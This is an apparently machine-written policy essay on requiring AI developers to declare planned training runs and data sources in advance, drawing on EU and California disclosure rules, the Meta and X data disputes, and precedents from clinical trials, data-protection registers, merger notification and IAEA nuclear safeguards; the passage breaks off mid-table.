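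A registry could use both tests. Companies that spend above the limit would report their large planned jobs, including post-training, every quarter and update the entries when plans changed. Everyone else would file only for a run expected to pass 10^26 FLOP, which would cover a newcomer, a state laboratory or an open-weight developer with an unusually large project. The two tests would still miss a small group that trained a dangerous biology model on a hundred chips. To learn of that group in advance, the authority would have to collect plans from many harmless university laboratories too.

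## What would developers declare about their training data?

An official can work out a project's size from a compute estimate, but not whose writing, photographs or medical records will go into it. A data-access plan would cover that by stating what data the developer intends to obtain, from whom, by what means and on what legal basis. Belfield asks for a description of the pre-training data but doesn't say how detailed it should be, and none of the notification laws and drafts described so far requires a full plan.

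Developers already have to disclose some facts about their training data, but mostly when they release the model, which is too late for anyone to keep their material out of the training data.

### Six kinds of data

The EU has a form for finished models that could serve as a starting point. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sorts data by origin: public datasets, private datasets, web pages, users' data, synthetic data and everything else. A data-access plan could use similar headings and add separate ones for official records and biological sequences, which need closer attention. An imaginary developer might fill it in like this:

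| Data | Source | Means of access | Legal basis | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | News sites, forums and reference works, with a list of the largest | The developer's own crawler, a program that visits and copies pages | EU exception for text and data mining, or fair use in the US; legitimate interests for personal data | Obey owners' opt-outs, stay out of paywalled pages, strip out contact details |
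| Licensed collections | Named publishers and picture archives | Files delivered under contract | The licence | Delete the files when the licence ends |
| Users' own content | Public posts and chats on the developer's products | Copies from its own servers | Consent or legitimate interests | Advance notice, an objection form, no children's accounts |
| Public-sector and health records | Courts, statistics offices, hospitals | Download for court rulings; a secure facility for patient records | Open-data licence; a permit and the extra conditions for health data | Replace names with codes, let no raw records leave the facility |
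| Biological sequences | Public databases of genes and proteins | Download | The database's terms; consent for human genomes | Leave out viruses that infect people |
| Synthetic data | A named AI model | Generation in-house | That model's terms of use | Screen the output, describe what the first model learned from |

The means of access should have its own column because the same material can be lawful or unlawful depending on how a developer got it. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a licence, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors about $1.5 billion over the pirated copies. A plan that listed only "books, fair use" would not have told an official that some of the books were pirated.

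A developer may need two legal bases to train on a single web page. If a forum post names the author's neighbour, the developer needs one basis in copyright law to copy the text and another in privacy law to process the neighbour's details. In Europe, the copyright basis is usually an exception for text and data mining, which applies unless the owner has opted out. The privacy basis is usually "legitimate interests", which lets a company use personal data without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own.

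Patient records face stricter rules. Under the European Health Data Space, a 2025 law, developers will need a permit from a public body before they train on patient records, and they will have to do the work in a secure facility. Most of these rules start in 2029. Applicants will have to explain why they want the records and how they will protect them, so the developer's data plan would mostly repeat the application. The EU also wants to widen access. The Council of the European Union has published a description of planned "data labs" that would offer pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. This makes patients harder to identify, but someone with enough other information may still be able to identify them.

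A declaration about biological sequences is most useful if it lists which organisms the data covers and what the developer has removed. Ownership is rarely the main concern. Anyone can download most sequences, so an official would learn very little about the danger from the words "public database."

The entry for synthetic data on the European form includes a general description of the training data for the model that generated it. This is partly to stop developers from getting around the form's other questions. Otherwise, a developer could train one model on scraped novels, use it to generate millions of pages, and then report that its next model was trained only on AI-generated text.

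### Why objections work best beforehand

Before training, a developer can honour an objection to a file by deleting it. Once training has begun, the file and trillions of other words have each slightly changed a very large number of parameters, so the developer can't simply subtract the file's effect. The only sure remedy is to train again without it, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, but it is hard to prove that the knowledge has gone.

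Regulators accept this limit. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the European Commission's guidelines do not require developers of older models to retrain them or make them unlearn data if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. A novelist can still sue for money after training, but money is little help to someone whose medical history a model can now repeat.

A plan declared before training can still come too late to prevent data collection, which for much of the web happened long ago. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the company's crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI doesn't explain why the data starts before its founding in 2015. A plan filed in 2025 would have been too late for anyone to stop copying done a decade earlier, but it could still have given people the chance to have those copies left out of the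 next training run. A registry would therefore need developers to declare new sources before collecting from them and previously collected data before reusing it.

### The European summary

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content by the time they place the model on the EU market. The Act's 2027 deadline for older models also applies to this summary. If a developer later trains a model on more data that requires a change to the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

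The developer must list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content they supplied. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Such a list will probably include a popular news site but almost never a small blog. For licensed data, the developer has to say only whether it has such licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. It reports the total amount of each type of data in one of three bands. The highest band for text is anything above 10 trillion tokens, so models trained on 11 trillion and 40 trillion tokens would look the same. Open Future, which campaigns for open access to knowledge, had proposed precise figures, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting these ranges instead.

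OpenAI's summary for Astra is dated 2 September 2026, one day before the model went on sale in Europe. Some of the training data was only four weeks old. In the field for a list of domains, OpenAI describes kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals", without naming any. It answers "no" to whether it trained on users' interactions with the AI model and "yes" for its other products, giving ChatGPT and Codex as examples. Even after several readings, these answers may leave ChatGPT users unsure whether OpenAI trained on their chats.

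At first, most large developers published nothing. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four labelled summaries and a similar document from Microsoft. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), in Tech Policy Press, suggested this was because the duty to publish already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

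Many more summaries exist now. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that grades them, has found 80, and lists 46 models that seem to need one but don't have it. Most of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it has graded get a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Apertus, from a Swiss public initiative, gets an A and an A+, which shows that a developer can fill in the form properly. The lab grades optional questions as if they were compulsory, to reward fuller answers, so a poor grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law.

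In late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. These developers had not published the form or had ignored informal questions. Identifying them takes some work because, as Maynard points out in *EU AI Act training transparency*, there is no central list. Each company publishes its summary wherever it likes. A registry would at least put the documents in one place.

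### California and the bills in Congress

California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), known as AB 2013, applies at a similar point. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers to post documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to the public in the state. It also covers systems released since the start of 2022. The developer must address twelve points, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them.

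One of the twelve disclosures AB 2013 requires is the date on which the developer first used each dataset. In a plan, this would be a forecast that people could act on, but under AB 2013 they learn the date after it has passed. The law exempts systems made only for security, for flying aircraft or for federal defence. It also doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own staff, because it applies only to publicly available systems. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law requires a "high-level" summary without defining the term, and contains no enforcement mechanism.

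The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Representative Adam Schiff introduced in April 2024, would instead have required developers to send the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works in a training dataset at least 30 days before releasing the system to consumers. The office would have published the notices in a database. Thirty days is more warning than Astra's one day, but rights holders would still have been objecting after the model was trained. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

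The TRAIN Act, which senators introduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners obtain a subpoena for a developer's training records if they believed in good faith that the developer had used their work. It would not set a filing date. The subpoena would help an illustrator who had already seen a model imitate her style, but not one who wanted to keep her drawings out of the training data. In February 2026 Schiff, by then a senator, and Senator John Curtis introduced the CLEAR Act, which revives the idea of a notice to the Copyright Office before release. Congress has not passed either bill.

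| Measure | Status | When disclosure is due |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | By the day the model goes on the EU market |
| California AB 2013 | In force, under challenge in court | Before each public release or substantial modification |
| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act | Lapsed | 30 days before release to consumers |
| TRAIN Act | Bill | When a copyright owner obtains a subpoena |
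| CLEAR Act | Bill | Before release |
| EU privacy impact assessment | In force | Before risky processing, but normally not filed |

### The exception in privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before training on personal data if the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment describes the planned processing and its purpose, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. This is close to a data-access plan for personal data.

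Usually the company keeps the assessment in its own files. It has to consult the regulator only if it concludes that the risk would remain high despite its safeguards. The regulator then has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or up to fourteen if the case is complex, and can pause the deadline while it waits for information. It can also ban the processing. For a company that has to consult, the law works much like a waiting period of about two to three months.

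This approach is weak because the company judges its own safeguards. If it decides that an objection form and a filter for names have reduced the risk enough, it can start without telling anyone, and it has an obvious incentive to decide that. The GDPR also replaced an older system in which companies notified regulators of most data processing, so regulators no longer have a general list they can use to choose which companies to question. And privacy law doesn't cover a virus genome or a licensed film archive that contains no personal data.

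Critics of registries think even this much is a burden. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) is one of several signs that the slower rollout is now treated as an argument in itself against data protection rules. Companies and their critics had already fought over such delays in 2024.

### Meta and X in the summer of 2024

In May 2024 Meta told its European users that from 26 June it would train AI models on their public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said it had informed European regulators in March. On 6 June the privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead regulator because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, asked Meta to delay, and the company paused the plan on 14 June.

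The Irish regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for a common position. In December the board answered that legitimate interests could justify training in some cases, and that unlawful training might make later use of the model unlawful too. Meta announced in April 2025 that training would start on 27 May. By then it had agreed to give people clearer and longer notice, make the objection form easier to use and do more to remove identifying details.

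A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training on users' public posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before Meta was due to start. In a provisional assessment, it found that Meta's interest in training outweighed the users' interests, partly because the posts were already public and users could either object or make them private. The ruling came from one German court in urgent proceedings, so it doesn't settle the matter for Europe.

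X, which had the same lead regulator, gave much less warning. On 7 May 2024 it began training its Grok model on European users' public posts, but it did not offer them an opt-out until mid-July. Many users learned of the training at the end of July, when people noticed a setting that X had switched on by default. In early August the Irish regulator went to the High Court in Dublin, using an emergency power for the first time. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made that commitment permanent.

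The regulator got both Meta and X to halt, and X did so quickly. But X had already been processing its users' posts for twelve weeks, while Meta's users had a chance to object before the company used theirs. Even if a company promises not to use posts again, it cannot easily remove what a model has already learned from them. Meta's early announcement was therefore very valuable to the people who objected to its plan, even though Meta won in the end.

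Giving early notice of its plans delayed Meta by eleven months. In a September 2024 open letter, its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and 48 others blamed "inconsistent regulatory decision making" for Europe's weakness in AI, as Pinsent Masons' *Let data be used to train AI, EU urged* reported. They have a point, because a company that announces its plans should be able to learn in less than a year whether it may carry them out. Much of the delay arose because regulators had not yet agreed what the law meant. A registry would not have settled that disagreement, but one that only required developers to give notice would not have caused the delay.

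Meta says regulators had known about its plan since March, but the pause came only in June, after users had read the notice and noyb had complained. This timing also suggests that a purely confidential registry might not have been enough to prompt the pause.

### Lawsuits

According to Belfield, companies say they keep their training data secret because it is commercially valuable, while others allege that they do so because disclosure would reveal copyrighted material and give evidence to people who want to sue.

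The second reason carries little weight if a developer has copied works illegally, since the owners of those works are exactly the people who ought to know. It is more serious for a developer that honestly doesn't know whether its copying is legal, and for much of the past few years no American developer could be sure. A plan filed in advance could hurt such a company more than a summary published at release. American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful copyright infringement, against a normal maximum of $30,000, and a lawyer could present the plan as proof that the company knew what it was doing. (Anthropic's settlement came to about $3,000 per book.)

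A developer that feared its declaration would be used against it in court could write as vaguely as possible or leave out the riskiest dataset. A law could limit the use of declarations as evidence, though authors would resist any rule that made it harder to prove their case. A careful record may also help an honest developer. A developer that wrote down before training that it had bought the books, scanned them and taken legal advice would be in a better position than one that had to reconstruct its reasons after being sued.

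### Commercial secrets

xAI, the maker of Grok, has taken the commercial objection to court. It told a federal judge that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" protection for trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). The judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case went on. As PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had argued in generalities and had not claimed that its own datasets or its ways of cleaning them were unusual. The company appealed. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

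xAI came closer to winning on free speech. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would eventually succeed, but treated the disclosures as commercial speech, which American law protects less strongly, because they help customers compare products. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting the state on similar grounds. That reasoning fits a public declaration before training less well, because there is no product yet for a customer to compare. The judge also distinguished between making a company speak to the public and making it report to the government. A registry that took most of its information in confidence might therefore be easier to defend in court than AB 2013 is.

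The obvious compromise is to publish the categories and file the details confidentially. The public part would give the kinds of data, the products whose users are affected, the collection dates and a deadline for objections. Only the authority would see the full list of domains, the suppliers, the quantities and the filters. The European form already divides information this way, since it requires much more detail about public web pages than about licensed archives and does not require the exact mix of sources.

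Owners of small websites still cannot object to a plan if they don't know it includes their sites. The European Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain, but this disclosure is voluntary and comes after the scraping. A registry could require developers to tell anyone who proves they control a site whether the plan includes it, before training begins. A rival could learn only about its own sites, which it could mostly work out already from its records of visiting crawlers.

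### Data that changes during training

Developers also object that they don't know the final data mixture when they start. They test different proportions in small runs, find that a model is weak in Polish or chemistry, and buy or generate more data to fix it. Astra's latest data arrived less than a month before release. Requiring a new declaration for every adjustment would produce many filings that nobody would read.

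But this uncertainty is also a reason to start the record early. The law firm Perkins Coie warns that because training sets grow and change over time, AB 2013 may force developers to document them retroactively. A company that had filed a plan and kept it up to date would already have done most of that work.

Developers could declare ranges and update the plan only for material changes, meaning those that affect a new group of people or create a new kind of risk. Suppose a developer declares 40 trillion tokens, 50 to 70% of them from the web. Reducing the web share from 65% to 55% would need no update, even though that is a change of 4 trillion tokens. Adding hospital records would need an update before the developer collected them, even if they made up only 0.1% of the data, or 40 billion tokens. So would adding virus genomes for the first time, or deciding to train on private messages after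 declaring only public posts.

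## What happened when other sectors required advance declarations?

Governments keep many registers of risky products and the people who handle them. McKernon and colleagues describe several, including the EU's register of chemicals that companies make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and an American database of organisations that handle dangerous pathogens. Most of these registers record things that already exist, whereas a registry of intent would record plans. Rules for clinical trials, data processing, mergers and nuclear plants have also required organisations to declare their plans in advance.

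Clinical trials provide by far the best evidence. Their registries are public, so outsiders have been able to compare thousands of entries with what researchers later did.

### How trial registration became normal

Before registries, a company that disliked a clinical trial's results could keep them to itself, and few outsiders would know that the trial had taken place. In 2004, GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over suppressed results which showed that an antidepressant increased suicidal thoughts in children, according to *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005).

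A 1997 American law required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, and the government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Many researchers did not comply. In September 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that it would not publish a trial unless its researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling from July 2005, and researchers with trials already under way had until that September to register them.

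After journal editors made registration a condition of publication, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73%, from 13,153 in May 2005 to 22,714 in October, Zarin and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Part of the increase was a backlog of older trials, so it overstates the number of advance declarations. The editors had no power to fine anyone, but researchers need to publish in good journals, and the rule achieved more in five months than the law had in several years.

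Congress passed a broader law in 2007, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act. It covers most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and medical devices, apart from the earliest safety studies. Researchers must register within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, so the filing can arrive shortly after the project starts, as it can under the EU's AI Act. They must also report the results within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the rule that settled which trials it covered did not take effect until 2017.

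Neither the journals' rule nor the law achieved full compliance. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials with completion dates from 2014 to 2017 and found that researchers had registered 64% of them before the trials began. Some of the rest were probably legal, because the law exempts certain trials and allows registration up to 21 days after a trial begins, but they would still have broken the journals' rule.

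### Heart trials before and after registration

An entry in the registry has to name the trial's primary outcome, the measure by which the researchers will judge the treatment. Researchers usually measure many outcomes, and if they choose the primary one after seeing the data, they can often report a significant result for a drug that does nothing. Suppose a team measures ten unrelated outcomes for such a drug, each with a 5% chance of looking statistically significant by luck. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

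In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked for signs that registration had reduced this practice. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

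Other results from the later trials point to a possible explanation. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have reported nearly half of these trials as successes, which is not far from the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Researchers might have started comparing new drugs with effective older ones, which would make a benefit harder to show, but the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after). Unpublished failures are also an unlikely cause, because researchers publish nearly all of the institute's large trials.

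Other explanations are possible. Ordinary heart care improved over these decades, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say that they cannot infer cause.

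The dates in the study's tables suggest a further reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding in the 1990s, before ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Their researchers could have registered before analysing the results, but most could not have registered before starting the trial. Only one of the 18 trials found a benefit. Registration may still have kept these researchers honest when they wrote up their results, but the study provides very little evidence about the value of filing before a project begins.

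AI developers face a similar temptation, because they run many tests on a new model and can advertise the ones that went well. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from social media. A team that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, mainly because so few posts do. With the same data, it can explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. Both results are true, but a team that tried both might publish only the first.

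Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers file twice, once before training to define the problem and the measures of success, and again before the final test. When machine learning researchers tried a version of this, several might have overestimated their model's performance if they had not followed the protocol. Two filings would suit a registry of intent because a developer could name its main safety tests before training and settle the details once it had a model to test.

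### Outcomes changed without notice

A declared outcome restrains researchers only if somebody compares it with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed a guideline that requires authors to report the outcomes they specified in advance and explain any changes. Of the 67 trials, 58 did not follow the guideline.

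That number overstates the problem, because a single missing minor outcome was enough for a trial to count. More seriously, 13 of the trials left out a primary outcome that the researchers had declared. Researchers also added 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying they were new. The guideline allowed them to add outcomes if they disclosed the change, but they acknowledged only about 14% of all additions.

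Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20 but took 150 days on average. Some editors disagreed with the guideline their journals had endorsed. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect the main results.

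Four of the five journals had helped to introduce the rule requiring researchers to register their plans a decade earlier, but they had not reliably checked whether researchers kept to those plans. Checking was slow but feasible, taking between one and seven hours per trial. An AI authority that received a few dozen declarations a year could easily spend that long on each, though it would also need a later report from the developer to compare with the plan.

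### Late results and missing fines

Trial registration has worked worst at getting researchers to report their results later. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due under the American law by September 2019. Researchers had reported results on time for 1,722 of them (41%), late for 964 and not at all for 1,523.

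The organisations responsible for the unreported and late trials faced little risk of being fined. The maximum fine had risen with inflation to $12,103 a day, so a trial that was a year overdue could have cost its sponsor about $4.4 million. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion, but they could not find any fines that had been issued. Government bodies that sponsored trials had the worst record, reporting only 31% on time.

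The law still had some effect. Many more sponsors submitted results as the deadline approached, even though nobody was punishing those who missed it. Companies were much more likely to report on time than universities and hospitals, and organisations that ran many trials did better than those that ran few. This is mildly encouraging for a registry of intent, because most of its declarations would come from large companies with lawyers and compliance staff. But companies' overdue trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported.

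The FDA told DeVito and colleagues in 2018 that it wanted voluntary compliance and would concentrate on the riskiest cases. It has since become a little more active. As of April 2026, it had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). In July 2026 the list of notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page showed no fines against the eight recipients. The agency wrote to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the FDA refused a petition from campaigners to impose fines, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings.

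On 30 March 2026 the FDA also sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. Its analysis found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to need them. The equivalent share in DeVito and colleagues' study was 36%, so reporting may have improved, but it is hard to be sure because the FDA did not disclose which period it had examined, as King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that 6,763 studies linked to newly approved drugs also took longer to post results, on average, than the year the law allows.

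People disagree about why so many results are missing. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold accept that this happens sometimes, but in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff who leave, and confusion about who is responsible. Sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists. If they are right, an AI authority could prevent many late updates by requiring a named contact for each project and sending reminders, though neither measure would do much about a company that was hiding something.

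Goldacre, DeVito and their colleagues could do this work only because anyone can download the whole registry. This limits the comparison with AI, because AI declarations might be mostly confidential. Outsiders then couldn't count late reports or notice a missing test, and the authority would have to audit both the developers and itself.

### Europe's registers of data processing

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required organisations to notify a national regulator before they began processing personal data by computer. They had to state their name and address, the purpose of the processing, the kinds of people and data involved, who would receive the data, any planned transfers outside the EU, and in general terms how they would keep the data secure. The regulator put everything except the security measures in a register that the public could consult. An AI developer's data plan would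 include some of the same information.

The duty applied to almost every organisation with a computer, from banks to dentists. Governments could exempt low-risk processing or organisations that appointed an independent data protection officer, and Germany relied heavily on this second exemption. Britain required far more organisations to register, and by the mid-2010s its register had about 400,000 entries. Many were nearly identical because the regulator supplied standard wording for common purposes such as "staff administration". A customer who looked up her bank would learn little she didn't already know, such as that it handled its customers' financial details.

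Failing to register was a criminal offence in Britain, but courts typically fined offenders only a few hundred pounds. The directive also required governments to identify especially risky kinds of processing, which regulators would examine before the processing began. This could have directed officials to the few filings that deserved attention. Britain included this power in its law but never specified any processing it covered.

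In 2012 the European Commission estimated that the notification duty cost businesses €130 million a year, and proposed abolishing it. The duty ended in 2018, when the GDPR replaced the directive. According to a recital in the GDPR, notification had created administrative and financial burdens without always improving the protection of personal data. Most organisations now keep their own records instead. Britain has kept part of the old register as a way to fund its regulator. It still charges organisations an annual data protection fee and publishes a list of those that pay.

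Opponents of an AI registry can fairly cite this case, since the duty was much like the one they oppose and the legislators who abolished it had more than a decade of experience with it. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the €130 million is an estimate of costs and nobody did a before-and-after study of the benefits like Kaplan and Irvin's. Much of the trouble also came from scale, since no regulator could carefully read 400,000 entries, though a small office could read 30. The European experience is a much stronger argument against a low compute threshold than against registration itself.

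It also suggests that, even with few declarations, developers could settle on safe standard phrases, such as "publicly available data" or "appropriate security measures". Officials would then learn as little as the bank's customer did.

### Mergers

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies in the United States to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before certain mergers, and usually to wait 30 days before completing them. In 2025 the rule generally applied to deals above $126.4 million. Officials who want to look more closely can demand further documents, and the companies must then supply them and wait another 30 days. In the 2022 fiscal year the agencies received notice of 3,152 deals and made a second demand in 47.

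Officials therefore have to decide within a month whether each filing deserves more attention, and they usually decide it doesn't. The European data directive did not require regulators to make this choice.

A company that breaks the rule can be penalized up to $53,088 a day, according to Nixon Peabody's *Private equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations* (2026). A year's violation could cost about $19 million. Most penalties have been smaller. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, a record at the time for taking control of a business too early. According to the Justice Department's *Oil Companies to Pay Record Civil Penalty for Violating Antitrust Pre-Transaction Notification*, Verdun had agreed to buy EP Energy for $1.4 billion in 2021. Before the waiting period ended, EP let Verdun and a sister company, XCL, run important parts of its daily business,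 and EP's planned drilling stopped.

The penalty was 0.4% of the price of the deal, and Duane Morris' *FTC Reaches Record $5.6M “Gun-Jumping” Settlement Related To Oil Deal* calls enforcement of this kind extremely rare. The offence was acting before a waiting period ended, so a basic registry of intent, which has no waiting period, would have no equivalent. An AI rule with a waiting period would have one, but defining what counts as starting would be awkward, because the regulator would have to say which small test runs a company could do while it waited.

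A much larger case followed in August 2026, when the private equity firm KKR agreed to a $250 million penalty, according to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). This was more than 20 times any earlier penalty under the Act. The Justice Department alleged violations in at least 16 deals in 2021 and 2022. It said KKR had altered documents in its filings for eight deals, left out required documents for ten, and failed to file at all for two. KKR disputes this account, and the proposed settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to MLex's *KKR to pay record $250M fine to US DOJ* (2026).

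If the allegations are correct, KKR usually did file, but left out or changed information that mattered. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Files Unprecedented Suit Challenging Allegedly Deficient HSR Filings*, the missing papers included internal studies of market shares and competition. Requiring such papers is one of the merger rule's best features, because companies write them for their own executives and not to please officials. An AI authority could similarly ask for the memo in which a company's leaders approved a training run. But the allegations against KKR suggest that companies may edit such documents before sending them. Enforcement was also slow, as the Justice Department investigated for nearly three years before it sued, and the settlement came more than a year and a half after that.

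A large merger is hard to hide completely. The buyer and the seller both know about it, and normally both have to file. Banks lend the money, lawyers draft the contracts, and employees, customers and competitors will notice the new owner once the deal closes. Officials who discover an unreported merger can still go to court to break it up.

A training run can involve only one company's staff and computers, and it requires no transfer of ownership. A firm that rents out chips may know that a customer is running a large job, and a power company may see the demand for electricity, but neither necessarily knows what the job is for. AI regulators therefore can't assume they will find out about nearly every project, as merger regulators more or less can with mergers.

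### Nuclear plants and modified Code 3.1

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Countries tell the agency how each plant works by submitting design information, which covers the plant's purpose, capacity and layout and how nuclear material will move through it. Inspectors compare this description with the building and decide where to put cameras and seals. Both tasks are much easier before the plant is running.

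Originally, countries normally had to give the IAEA the information at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. A government could therefore build almost an entire enrichment plant, which makes uranium suitable for reactors or bombs, without telling the agency. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1992 the IAEA's board asked for earlier notice. The new rule, known as modified Code 3.1, requires a country to inform the agency as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction. A registry of intent would similarly move AI reporting from shortly before release to the planning stage.

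Countries had to accept the change one by one. Iran was still under the old rule in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed that the country was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran could argue that it did not yet have to provide the plant's design. It accepted the new rule, modified Code 3.1, in February 2003. In March 2007, days after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran announced that it was suspending the new rule and returning to the old one. The IAEA replied that a country could not do this on its own.

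On 21 September 2009 Iran told the agency that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site, in mountain tunnels at Fordow, near Qom. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in 2007 and did not expect to operate it until 2011. By those dates, its notice was more than a year early under the old rule but about two years late under modified Code 3.1.

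The IAEA concluded that Iran had breached its obligations, and its board rebuked Iran that November. The Security Council imposed further sanctions in June 2010, partly because of Fordow and partly because Iran had refused to stop enriching uranium. Iran kept the plant. It agreed to apply modified Code 3.1 again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021.

Intelligence services, not the early-notice rule, uncovered Fordow, and Iran may have written to the IAEA only because it knew or suspected that they had. But the rule let the IAEA call Iran's failure to declare the plant a breach before any uranium arrived, and other governments did not first have to prove what the plant was for. Without the rule, the unfinished tunnels would have been a legal construction project that Iran had not yet mentioned. An AI authority that discovered an undeclared training run could similarly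 act on the missing declaration before anyone had tested the model.

Fordow is only one case, and it involved a government. A company cannot suspend a law in its own country, so Iran's legal manoeuvre is a problem mainly for an international registry. An enrichment plant also takes years to build, and satellites can photograph the construction. A developer can train a model in a few months inside an existing data centre that also has ordinary uses, so outsiders have less time to notice and fewer signs to look for.

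### Visibility, use and penalties

| Activity | Visibility to outsiders | Use made of the filings | Penalties in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Medium: hospitals and patients know, but results are easy to withhold | Researchers check them against papers; journals and officials have done much less | Journals may refuse unregistered trials; no fines found for late results |
| Data processing | Low: it happens on an organisation's own computers | Little: too many routine entries to read | Small fines in Britain for failing to register |
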